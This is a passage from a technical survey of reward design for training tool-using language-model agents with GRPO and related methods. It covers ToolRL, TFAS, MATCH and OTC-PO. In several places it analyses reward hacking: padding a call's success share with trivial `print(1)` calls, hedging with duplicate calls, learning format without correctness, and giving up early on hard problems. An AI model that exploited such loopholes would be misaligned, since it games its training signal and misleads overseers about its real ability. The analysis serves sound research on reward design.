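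Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and varied where the error text appeared. Most models in their first study retried too rarely, the opposite problem to Gumaan's. After a temporary failure such as a dropped connection, the right action was to repeat the call. With the error left in the tool's message, five of six models did this in at most 37% of cases. When the software removed the failed exchange and put the error in a note in the user's message, the same five models nearly always acted correctly.

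However, removing the failed exchange had a serious side effect in Llama models. When the agent lacked permission for a call, the right action was to stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 95% of cases with the original tool message. The rate fell to 2% when a note with explicit guidance replaced the failed exchange, but was 100% when the exchange stayed and the same note followed in a new user turn.

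On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, the version that kept the exchange raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The ToolMaze gains required no training, so how the software reports errors is worth checking before changing the reward.

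### Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping

Wang and colleagues call their training method Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS). It gives each trajectory a second score, the share of its tool calls that were valid and ran:

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\text{valid calls}}{\text{all calls}}, \qquad R_{\text{tool}} = 0 \text{ if the agent made no calls}$$

GRPO's usual formula turns this score into an advantage within the group of attempts at the same task:

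$$A_{\text{tool}} = \frac{R_{\text{tool}} - \text{mean}(R_{\text{tool}})}{\text{std}(R_{\text{tool}})}$$

The reward for task success goes through the same formula separately and gives $A_{\text{acc}}$. TFAS then mixes the two:

$$\hat{A} = (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{acc}} + \lambda\,A_{\text{tool}}$$

TFAS assigns this one number to every token in the trajectory, so a broken call gets the same number as the call that repaired it. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for mathematics with Python and 0.17 for ALFWorld.

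The next table compares TFAS with ToRL's flat penalty and with a reward of 1 or 0 for the answer plus half the share of valid calls. The first four rows are the digit-sum attempts, whose shares of valid calls are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0. The last two rows come from a group of four attempts that all gave wrong answers. Two of them ran all their code, and the other two each made one call that failed.

| Attempt | Flat penalty | Share added to reward | TFAS, λ = 0.5 | TFAS, λ = 0.17 |
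|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.21 | +1.15 | +0.95 | +0.98 |
| Repaired success | +0.73 | +0.73 | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Clean miss | −0.73 | −0.52 | −0.05 | −0.68 |
| Abandoned attempt | −1.21 | −1.36 | −1.25 | −1.09 |
| All-wrong group, code ran | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| All-wrong group, code failed | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.17 |

In the group where every answer is wrong, $A_{\text{acc}}$ is zero for every member, so only $\lambda A_{\text{tool}}$ remains. Reducing $\lambda$ weakens the execution signal in proportion, but reducing a flat penalty would not.

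An attempt that makes no calls avoids the flat penalty, but TFAS scores it zero, the same as an attempt in which every call failed.

The weight limits the overall strength of the signal, but a small difference in shares can still produce as large an advantage as a big one. If the four shares are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95, the advantages in an all-wrong group are $+\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates grows as the spread of rewards within a group shrinks. This is a concern for TFAS once nearly all calls run and the remaining differences are mostly chance. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar problem with penalties for long answers. When every attempt has the same outcome, slight differences in length determine the whole advantage and can push the model towards ever shorter responses.

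### Results on ReTool and ALFWorld

Wang and colleagues compared three training methods. The first rewarded only the outcome, the second added the share of valid calls to that reward, and the third, TFAS, gave that share the same weight as the second did. In the ReTool setting, agents use Python to solve competition mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy followed by average Error Token Density.

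| Setting | Outcome only | Share added to reward | TFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B model | 50.4% / 1.8% | 52.5% / 1.9% | 54.7% / 0.9% |
| ReTool, 8B model | 55.1% / 0.8% | 56.2% / 1.0% | 58.4% / 0.6% |
| ALFWorld, 4B model | 17.8% / 23.7% | 20.9% / 36.1% | 24.3% / 10.1% |
| ALFWorld, 8B model | 31.2% / 8.7% | 33.6% / 8.0% | 41.2% / 2.8% |

TFAS had the highest accuracy and lowest density in all four settings and in two further settings with chart-reading tools. Adding the share to the reward also improved accuracy, but it increased density in both ReTool settings and for the 4B model in ALFWorld.

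The increase in ALFWorld is odd because the proportion of games with any error fell from 84.2% to 66.7%. The games that did contain errors must have contained far more of them, or longer ones. Dividing average density by the proportion of games with errors gives about 28% for outcome-only training, 54% when the share was part of the reward, and 16% for TFAS. With the share in the reward, the agent apparently got stuck more badly once it had made an error.

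Wang and colleagues point out that when two rewards are summed before normalisation, each reward's influence depends on how much it varies within the group, so that influence changes from task to task. This could make the execution signal unreliable, but it does not explain why density should rise.

The ALFWorld gains persisted when the team repeated the training three times. The 8B model averaged 41.4% with TFAS, 33.3% with the share added to the reward, and 31.2% with the outcome alone. The ReTool gains of 3 to 4 points over outcome-only training are less certain, because the test, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems and the team repeated only the ALFWorld training.

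A cleaner context probably does not explain the ReTool gains. For the 8B model, density fell from 0.83% to 0.61%, or by about two tokens in a thousand, while accuracy rose by 3.3 points. More likely, the agent learned to write more reliable code, or it benefited from a learning signal in groups where every attempt had the same outcome. Across all six settings, larger relative reductions in density went with larger gains in accuracy, in exactly the same order. This does not show that less failure text caused the gains, because an agent that has learned the task better also makes fewer errors.

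After TFAS, the 8B model also did better on ReTool problems where it had made an error, solving 53.6% of them, compared with 49.3% before training and 26.2% after outcome-only training. Each kind of training changes which attempts contain errors, so part of this difference may come from easier problems entering the group. In other experiments, outcome-only training has improved recovery.

### What TFAS can still reward

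An agent can raise its share of valid calls by running trivial code that cannot fail, as it can under Tool-R1's reward. If its only call fails, the share is 0%, but nine more calls of `print(1)` raise it to 90%. These extra calls also lower Error Token Density because they lengthen the history, so that measure would not reveal the padding. The number of calls per attempt would reveal it, but the main results do not include that number.

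TFAS gives a score of zero for making no calls. This removes the incentive to avoid tools, but it has a similar drawback because it encourages unnecessary calls. An agent that can solve an easy problem without tools can raise its share from 0 to 1 by making a pointless call before answering.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, clean execution can count as much as a correct answer. Suppose one attempt in a group of four is right, but one of its two calls failed. Another is wrong, but all its code ran. The other two are wrong, and half the calls in each failed. The right answer and the clean wrong answer both get an advantage of +0.58. With $\lambda = 0.17$, the right answer gets +1.34 and the clean wrong answer gets −0.18. Wang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ only on chart questions with a 4B model, where 0.5 worked best and larger values reduced accuracy.

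The share also counts failures that are not the agent's fault. If a service is briefly unavailable and the agent correctly repeats the call, which then succeeds, its share is 50%. Such failures are rare in Python and ALFWorld but more common with web services.

### Other ways to combine several rewards

TFAS takes its separate normalisation from *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026). They noticed that GRPO loses information by normalising the sum of the rewards. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, and the first attempt earns neither. GRPO gives the second attempt the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so earning both gives twice the advantage of earning one. It then normalises the summed advantages over the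 whole training batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calling, with one reward for the correct call and one for the required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. When they kept the summed reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

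Their programming experiment bears more directly on execution rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model to write programs, using one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short correct answers. They then added a reward for code that ran without errors. Under GDPO, this reduced the share of programs with errors on all four benchmarks, for example from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests, but the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. With GRPO's summed reward, the same addition raised the share of tests passed on three of the four.

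Separate normalisation helped in *The Cost of Failure* but not here. One reason may be that the model wrote a single program and never read its error messages, so having fewer failures could not improve any later step. The changes in tests passed are also small enough that chance could have played a part.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model tends to maximise an easy reward first, even when that reward has a lower weight. In their mathematics experiments, the easy reward was for short answers, and giving it only when the answer was correct raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%. *What Broke & Why* also recommends making extra rewards conditional on correctness, after four variants of GDPO failed to beat a baseline that did so. (One of the four ran out of memory, so the comparison is rough.) Code that runs is likewise easier to produce than a correct answer, but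 rewarding it only when the answer is correct would remove the reward from groups where every answer is wrong. In those groups, the reward gives TFAS a training signal that outcome-only training lacks.

Giving a separate signal a small weight does not make it useful. Wang's ALFWorld agents collapsed when rewarded for predicting the next observation. They no longer collapsed when Wang normalised that reward separately and gave it a small weight, but two runs reached only 27.9% and 32.1% success, compared with an average of 44.1% without the prediction reward. Rewarding valid calls may work better in the same game because an agent cannot complete a chore with commands that the game rejects, whereas it can predict its surroundings perfectly while doing nothing.

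Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, kept the summed reward and changed only the number that GRPO divides by:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

Here $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between reward terms $l$ and $m$ within the group. Any term that is the same for every attempt counts as zero. The ranking of attempts within a group stays the same as in GRPO, but some groups now influence training more than others.

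The coding reward in *CorrGRPO* includes 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. Suppose all four attempts at a problem fail the tests, two run without errors, and nothing else differs. Only one reward term varies, so the denominator in the advantage calculation is 1 and the advantages are ±0.125. If instead two attempts pass the tests and only that term varies, the advantages are ±0.30, so the group with correct answers counts more than twice as much as the all-wrong group. GRPO would give ±1 in both cases, so the two groups would count equally.

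Hu and colleagues trained a 7B coding model this way and tested it on 228 programming problems. It solved 24.1% of them, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. But its code ran without errors on only 80.7% of problems, compared with 85.5% for GRPO. One would expect this if GRPO had partly trained the model to write programs that run but are wrong.

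## ToolRL and partial credit for the right tool and arguments

A reward for running without errors doesn't measure whether the agent made the right call. If an agent asks a currency service for the wrong day's exchange rate, it gets a number back and no error. When the training data include a correct call for each step, training can reward the agent for matching it. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) gave separate credit for the tool's name, the names of its arguments and their values. (ToolRL is a different project from ToRL.) They found that finer credit trained better agents, but another team found that an all-or-nothing match worked best.

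### How ToolRL scores a call

Let $G$ be the reference calls for one step and $P$ the calls the agent wrote. Three scores compare them:

- $r_{\text{name}}$ is the number of tool names that appear in both $G$ and $P$, divided by the number that appear in either.
- $r_{\text{param}}$ does the same for the argument names of each reference call, and adds up the results.
- $r_{\text{value}}$ counts the reference arguments that the agent filled with the right value.

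The highest possible total, $S_{\max}$, is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of reference arguments. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6\,\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. The total runs from −3 to 4. If there are several calls, the software pairs them with the reference calls in whichever way scores highest.

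Suppose the reference call is `get_exchange_rate(base="USD", target="JPY", date="2024-03-01")`, and the agent swaps the day and month and writes `2024-01-03`. The tool name earns 1 point, the argument names earn 1, and the values earn 2 out of 3, for a total of 4 out of 5. The reward is then 1 + 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 2.8. A perfect call earns 4, and a well-formatted call with nothing else right earns −2.

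The formula allows hedging. An agent unsure which of the two dates is right could write both calls and earn the full 4, because the best pairing ignores the extra call and the name score counts each tool only once.

### What happened when the reward changed

Qian and colleagues trained an agent on 4,000 examples from three public collections of tool calls. They split longer dialogues into single steps and put the recorded earlier steps in the prompt. The agent therefore never had to continue from its own mistaken call, so this training gave it no practice in recovery. The agent wrote its calls in JSON, not Python.

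The table gives the overall accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.2 model on version 3 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 33.0% | 22.1% |
| Imitating the 4,000 examples | 40.7% | 42.0% | 44.2% |
| ToolRL's reward | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| *Reward type* | | | |
| Bonus for longer reasoning | 33.2% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
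| The same, with a rising target length | 28.5% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| *Scale* | | | |
| Correctness from −1 to 1, not −3 to 3 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| *Change over training* | | | |
| Sudden shift from format to correctness | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual shift from format to correctness | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| *Granularity* | | | |
| Tool names and argument names must match exactly | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
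| Each call's arguments must match as a whole | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| The whole set of calls must match | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

A 7B Qwen model rose from 42.0% to 58.4% with ToolRL's reward, while imitation lowered it to 36.5%.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so shrinking the correctness range changes nothing when every attempt in the group has the same format score. The range can matter only in groups where format varies. Format includes whether the output should contain a tool call or a plain reply, and the 1.5B model got worse at part of this decision with the smaller range. Its accuracy at recognising that no available tool fits the request fell from 56.4% to 16.4%, while its accuracy on BFCL's synthetic function calls barely changed.

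The same breakdown complicates the result for granularity, because the effect varied by model. When the whole set of calls had to match to earn credit, the 1.5B model still wrote synthetic calls almost as well as before (76.4%, compared with 78.0%), but it recognised unsuitable tools only 12.2% of the time. The Llama model's score for writing calls fell from 74.4% to 52.0%. The 3B Qwen model lost only 1.6 points overall.

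The two models that lost most from coarse credit were also the weakest before training, which sparse rewards would explain. Qian and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, so a model that writes a perfect call one time in five will produce no perfect call in 41% of groups. In those groups, only partial credit can distinguish a nearly correct call from a bad one.

### Tool-N1 and the all-or-nothing match

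Zhang, Dong and colleagues (*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, 2025) gave a reward of 1 if the output had the right format and the call matched the reference in tool name and every argument, and 0 otherwise. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on data drawn from about 70,000 examples, then tried adding partial credit.

| Reward | BFCL average | BFCL real-world inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 84.8% | 80.4% |
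| Plus 0.2 for the right layout | 83.7% | 79.6% |
| Plus another 0.2 for the right tool name | 82.6% | 76.6% |

These averages cover only single-turn tasks, so they are not comparable with ToolRL's. Zhang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce the right format but only a partial match. This is plausible because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so a call that only names the right tool can get an advantage of +1 if no call in the group is fully correct.

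However, this scheme is a poor substitute for ToolRL's. It gives no credit for arguments, so a call with one wrong value earns the same reward as one with every value wrong. The model was also larger, so exact matches were probably common enough to learn from.

*ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards on a 7B model. Over five runs, ToolRL's reward averaged 57.0% on BFCL and Tool-N1's averaged 53.9%. The paper then improved on ToolRL by 3.3 points with a method that shifts the reward's weight from format to tool and argument names, and finally to argument values. It moves to the next stage when recent rewards show that the model has learned the current one. The method also skips examples that have become too easy or are still too hard, so the changing weights may account for only part of the gain.

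### MATCH and credit for arguments to the wrong tool

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, object that additive credit can "leak", meaning that an agent that calls the wrong tool can still earn most of the reward if its arguments happen to match. Their reward gives 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the argument names are also exactly right, and the last 0.3 if all the values are right too. A call to the wrong tool earns nothing. They also add a small term for format.

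The next table shows the scores for four correctly formatted attempts at the exchange-rate call. Each cell gives the reward, then the advantage within this group of four. The table leaves out MATCH's format term, which is the same for every attempt.

| Attempt | ToolRL as published | ToolRL, arguments count only for the right tool | Tool-N1 | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect call | 4 / +1.61 | 4 / +1.00 | 1 / +1.73 | 1 / +1.28 |
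| Wrong date | 2.8 / −0.23 | 2.8 / +0.46 | 0 / −0.58 | 0.7 / +0.47 |
| Argument named `day`, not `date` | 2.2 / −1.15 | 2.2 / +0.20 | 0 / −0.58 | 0.4 / −0.34 |
| Wrong tool, same arguments | 2.8 / −0.23 | −2 / −1.66 | 0 / −0.58 | 0 / −1.42 |

Under ToolRL's published formula, a call to the wrong tool gets the same reward as a call to the right tool with the wrong date. Gating, which gives credit for arguments only when the tool is right, fixes this by lowering the reward for the wrong tool. But that lower reward pulls the average below the reward for the wrong date, so training makes the wrong date more likely.

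ToolRL's agents may not have been trained with the leak. Feng and colleagues restate ToolRL's reward as giving credit for argument names only if the tool name is correct, as in the table's second scheme. If ToolRL's code worked that way, MATCH fixed a problem that existed only in the formula.

Liu and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on ToolRL's 4,000 examples. They tested each reward with and without a curriculum that picks examples near the limit of the model's current ability. Each cell shows accuracy on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use in dialogues, followed by accuracy on BFCL.

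| Reward | All examples | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 60.5% / 53.9% | 64.8% / 57.4% |
| ToolRL's | 64.3% / 57.7% | 65.3% / 60.1% |
| MATCH's | 66.7% / 59.6% | 72.2% / 62.9% |

Partial credit beat the all-or-nothing match in every comparison, and gated credit beat both. But MATCH's lead over ToolRL on API-Bank is 14 of 597 questions without the curriculum, which could be chance, and 41 with it, which is less likely to be chance. The all-or-nothing BFCL score without the curriculum was probably copied from Feng and colleagues' Tool-N1 result, since the two match to the last digit in every category, so it is not independent evidence.

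MATCH's reward is also coarser than ToolRL's in one respect, since a single wrong value loses all the credit for values. ToolRL's experiments suggest that this should hurt performance, so finer credit does not explain MATCH's gain. The choice of weights mattered little, as seven different splits between tool, argument names and values scored between 69.3% and 72.5% on API-Bank. Removing the credit for arguments altogether lowered the score to 64.2%, about the same as ToolRL's reward under the same curriculum.

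### Choosing among thousands of tools

All these experiments put the available tools in the prompt. That is impossible with thousands of tools, so the agent has to search for them first. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search a collection of 16,000 tools, reading five descriptions per search, and then name the tools a task needs.

They reward the search and the final selection separately. A search gets credit only if it is the first in that attempt to find one of the required tools, and the credit is larger when other attempts missed that tool. A successful search gets an advantage of +2 if only one attempt in five finds the tool, and zero if all five do. The final selection counts only in attempts that found every required tool, and it must match the reference set exactly. This keeps the agent from earning credit for guessing tools it never found.

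With a 7B model, ToolSearcher chose exactly the right set of tools for 27.8% of tasks, compared with 4.6% before training and 25.5% for GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. When Dai and colleagues removed the credit for searches, the share of required tools found by the agent's searches fell from 68.0% to 45.6%, and it searched about twice per task instead of four times. Removing the rules that match credit to each attempt's progress lowered the share of required tools found to 53.8%. The main experiments support staged credit, but they do not show that it beats ToolRL's additive reward because they do not include that reward.

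The training also helped with completing tasks. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, another model wrote and ran code using the tools that the trained agent selected. It completed 33.4% of tasks with ToolSearcher's selections and 27.7% with GDPO's.

### When the reference is only one of several right answers

Every reward in this section so far depends on a reference, which usually records only one way of doing a task. An agent that succeeds another way loses reward. For example, if the currency agent uses a different service that gives the same rate but takes different arguments, ToolRL's reward is −2, the same as for nonsense in the right format.

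The problem is worse for agents that write programs. One program can call several tools, loop over a list and pass results along in variables. If a task has three steps and each has two valid solutions, there are eight valid programs, and an exact match accepts only one. Even programs that make the same calls can differ in variable names or in the order of independent steps. The reward could instead be based on the calls each program makes, but recording them requires running the program, and then the reward could be based directly on the result.

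In *SpaceTools*, Chen, Uy and colleagues (2025) compare matching with real interaction. They trained a 3B vision-language model to answer questions about where objects are, using tools that point at objects, outline them and estimate depth. For one baseline, they split recorded solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 into single steps and applied Tool-N1's all-or-nothing match to each call, without running any tools during training. The table gives average scores on three spatial benchmarks.

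| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with all tools running, no demonstrations | 19.8 |
| Matching Claude's calls, no tools running | 38.1 |
| Imitating Claude's solutions | 39.2 |
| Imitating Claude, then reinforcement learning with tools running | 41.7 |
| Full SpaceTools method | 52.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that their full method beats matching by 14 points. Most of that gap is probably because the full method also learned from demonstrations by a second model, which was trained with only the pointing tool. Without those demonstrations, the lead shrinks to 3.6 points.

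Still, reinforcement learning with exact matching did no better than plain imitation. This may be because different arguments can work equally well. The outlining tool takes the coordinates of a point on the object, and many nearby points produce the same outline, but only the point Claude chose counts as an exact match. Another tool takes a block of Python, so a match would require the same program character for character. This baseline used all-or-nothing credit, so it does not show how ToolRL's partial credit would have done.

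In defence of reference matching, Zhang and colleagues point out that their software compares calls as structured data, so the agent may list the arguments in any order, whereas imitation penalises every departure from the recorded text. This doesn't help an agent that picks a different tool or writes "NYC" for "New York City".

Partial credit softens the penalty further. Under ToolRL, a valid call that differs from the reference in one of three values scores 2.8 out of 4. Qian and colleagues also show that agents trained this way can handle tasks with no reference calls. They gave the agents a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, 125 questions scored only on the final answer. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 60.0% and the 7B model's from 69.6% to 72.0%. The 7B model's gain is only three questions, but training on references at least did not make the agents worse at open-ended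 search.

The first row of the SpaceTools table also supports rewarding matches. Letting the model try all the tools freely, with no demonstrations, gave by far the worst result, because the model rarely found a useful sequence of calls. A matching reward doesn't depend on the model finding such a sequence by chance, so it can help early in training even if it limits the agent later.

A learned reward model can score tool calls without comparing them to a reference. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-R1 label each call in recorded search sessions. A call got a 1 if it was necessary for the task and well made, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a 3B model on 10,000 sessions to predict these labels. During the agent's training, the 3B model's score for each call supplemented the reward for the final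 answer, with a weight of only 0.01 under GRPO.

Compared with outcome-only training, this raised the average accuracy of agents that solve mathematics problems in Python from 43.2% to 45.4% with a 1.5B model and from 52.2% to 53.7% with a 7B model. Most of the 1.5B model's gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On questions that require web search, the gains were 1.2 points for a 3B model and 1.7 points for a 7B model.

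When Ma and colleagues normalised the scores of all calls in a GRPO group together, the agent learned to make fewer calls. Comparing each turn only with the same turn in other attempts raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%. They mainly compare their method with outcome-only training and other process rewards, not with ToolRL, so it remains open whether a learned judge beats partial credit when good references exist. The judge can accept a valid alternative that no reference contains, but it inherits DeepSeek-R1's mistakes about which calls were necessary.

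## Deciding whether running code is worth its cost

Designers who reward an agent for choosing the right tool assume that it should use one. Often the agent could answer directly, without the time and money it takes to run code. Some designers reward only the outcome and let the agent learn from that when to use a tool. Others penalize each tool call or, when a model uses its tools too little, reward calls.

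### Text or code on 144 tasks

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between reasoning in text and running Python. They collected 144 kinds of reasoning and planning tasks, such as stacking blocks in a given order or combining four numbers to make 24. They trained on 107 and held out 37 for testing.

Neither text nor code is the better way to answer every task. On the seven test tasks from SymBench, a set of symbolic puzzles, an untrained 14B Qwen2.5 model solved 22.3% of questions in text and 53.1% when it had to answer with code. On the other two groups of test tasks, code lowered its accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The untrained model also chose badly between the two methods, scoring 44.4% over all 37 tasks when it had a free choice, which is less than when it always wrote code.

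The team first had the models imitate 6,500 correct solutions by GPT-4o, many of which switch between text and code. The team then trained them with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer. An attempt gained 0.1 if every response had the required format and lost 0.1 otherwise, and it lost another 0.1 if it took more than six turns. Running code therefore carries no penalty in attempts of six turns or fewer, and no term favours code or text, so the agent has to learn from its results which one works.

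At first, GRPO raised accuracy by only 3.3 points when Chen and colleagues trained the model on all 107 tasks together, compared with 27.4 points when they trained it on a single task. They attribute the smaller gain to questions that the model nearly always or almost never solves, since under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all have the same result.

Their remedy was a staged curriculum. For each question they collected 20 answers, five from each of four setups: text only, code only, a free choice, and a free choice guided by a second copy of the model. If $p$ is the share of right answers, the question's "improvement potential" is

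$$\Pi = 4p(1-p)$$

which is 1 when half the answers are right and 0 when all or none are. Training began with the quarter of questions that had the highest potential and added the next quarter every 150 steps. Because the 20 answers come from different methods, a question that code solves and text does not gets a high score. The early stages should therefore contain many questions on which the choice matters.

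The table gives average accuracy on the 37 test tasks.

| Setup | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text only | 18.3% | 32.2% | 44.1% |
| Untrained, code only | 21.8% | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| Untrained, free choice | 20.1% | 38.1% | 44.4% |
| Imitation | 48.0% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO without stages | 51.5% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| Imitation, then GRPO staged by difficulty | 53.4% | 62.7% | 66.4% |
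| Imitation, then GRPO staged by potential | 58.0% | 66.6% | 72.4% |

GPT-4o, the source of the examples, scored 58.6% in text and 70.9% with OpenAI's own code interpreter.

The 14B model's 25-point lead over the code-only baseline exaggerates the value of choosing between text and code, because that baseline had no training. A fairer comparison used versions of the 7B model trained on the same number of GPT-4o examples, either all in text or all in code. Both improved less than the version trained on mixed examples, especially on the test tasks, so being able to switch seems to help.

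The small terms in the reward probably mattered much less than the curriculum. In an earlier version of the work, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded only correct results, used no curriculum, and reached 64.1% with the 14B model. The later version reached 63.6% when trained without stages, although it also used different examples and a different limit on code runs.

After GRPO training, the agents more often used code to check an answer they had already reached. Such a check is worthwhile if it catches an error, but a reward that penalizes every call discourages it.

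### Subtracting a cost or scaling the reward

The obvious way to charge for calls is to subtract a fixed cost $\lambda$ for each of the $m$ calls in an attempt:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - \lambda m$$

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, multiply instead. Their method, OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), assumes that each question has an optimal number of calls $n$, the fewest with which this particular model can answer it correctly. Training estimates $n$ as it goes. In the version for GRPO, the reward simplifies to

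$$R = R_{\text{answer}} \times \begin{cases} \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \\[2ex] \cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m+c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 or 0 and $c$ is the maximum number of calls. The factor is 1 when $m = n$ and shrinks as the agent makes more calls than it needs. A wrong answer earns 0 however many calls it took.

Suppose four attempts at the digit-sum task end in a right or a wrong answer after one or four calls. One call is enough, so $n = 1$, and the subtracted cost is 0.1 per call. Each cell gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage.

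| Attempt | Cost subtracted | Reward scaled by OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, one call | 0.9 / +1.25 | 1.00 / +1.43 |
| Right, four calls | 0.6 / +0.67 | 0.59 / +0.45 |
| Wrong, one call | −0.1 / −0.67 | 0 / −0.94 |
| Wrong, four calls | −0.4 / −1.25 | 0 / −0.94 |

Subtracting a penalty for each call puts the wrong answer with one call above the wrong answer with four. This does little harm in this mixed group, because both answers have negative advantages. But if all four answers are wrong, two after one call and two after four, the short attempts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, however small the penalty. The agent then learns to give up early on problems it can't yet solve. If the penalty is more than one third per call, even the right answer with four calls earns less than the wrong answer with one.

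When Wang and colleagues added their efficiency term to the reward for the answer, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. Multiplying the two terms instead is a form of gating. It removes the problem because when all four answers in a group are wrong, all four rewards are zero and the model isn't updated.

Scaling also changes which calls are worth making. With a limit of three calls, and $n = 0$ because the model has at some point answered the question without a call, a right answer after one call gets a reward of 0.81. The call is therefore worth making only if it multiplies the chance of a right answer by at least about 1.24. If the reward is instead reduced by 0.1 per call, the call has to raise that chance by at least 10 percentage points. On a hard question where code raises the success rate from 2% to 10%, the call is worth making under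 scaling but not under subtraction. On an easy question where code raises it from 80% to 95%, the call is worth making only under subtraction.

Scaling does not stop training from penalizing long attempts when every answer in the group is right. If two attempts made one call and two made four, the advantages are again +1 for the shorter attempts and −1 for the longer ones, so training discourages a correct four-call solution as strongly as it would a wrong answer. An agent that needs a second call to fix a failed first one also gets a lower reward, 0.87 instead of the 1 given for a clean success.

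### What the savings cost in accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared OTC-PO with otherwise identical training that left out the scaling. Their search agents answered questions from NQ, which mostly require a single fact, and from HotpotQA, which require facts from several pages. Their code agents followed ToRL's setup and could run code up to three times per problem.

| Agent and test | Calls per question | Accuracy |
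|---|---|---|
| Search, 3B, NQ | 1.7 → 1.0 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| Search, 3B, HotpotQA | 1.7 → 1.0 | 27.9% → 26.0% |
| Search, 7B, NQ | 3.3 → 1.0 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| Search, 7B, HotpotQA | 3.7 → 1.5 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| Code, 1.5B, AIME24 | 2.2 → 1.1 | 23.3% → 20.0% |
| Code, 1.5B, AIME25 | 2.3 → 1.1 | 23.3% → 20.0% |
| Code, 7B, AIME24 | 2.1 → 0.7 | 36.7% → 36.7% |
| Code, 7B, AIME25 | 2.1 → 0.8 | 26.7% → 23.3% |

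The search rows use PPO and the code rows use GRPO. The code agents cut their calls by at least half, and solved one fewer problem out of 30 on each of three tests and the same number on the fourth. Each loss could be due to chance, though no test showed a gain. The drop in searches is harder to attribute to the reward alone, because the team also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary. They didn't change the code agents' prompt.

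Search agents trained with GRPO became more accurate with OTC-PO. For example, the 7B model's accuracy on NQ rose from 39.9% to 44.4%. This may be because GRPO training was prone to collapse in these experiments and OTC-PO delayed the collapse.

Agents with similar average accuracy can differ on many individual questions. On NQ, the 7B agent trained with PPO and OTC-PO was right where the ordinary agent was wrong on 6.5% of questions, and wrong where the ordinary agent was right on 6.9%.

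Wang and colleagues also report tool productivity, the number of correct answers per 100 tool calls. On AIME24, it rose from 10.6 to 18.2 for the 1.5B model, even though the model solved one fewer problem. An agent can score very high on this measure by giving up on hard questions, so it should be reported with accuracy.

The conference version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, describes accuracy as comparable, particularly for larger models. However, OTC-PO broke down on a still larger model in *CARE-PO* (2026), which trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The 27B model's calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300, while the two smaller models did not collapse.

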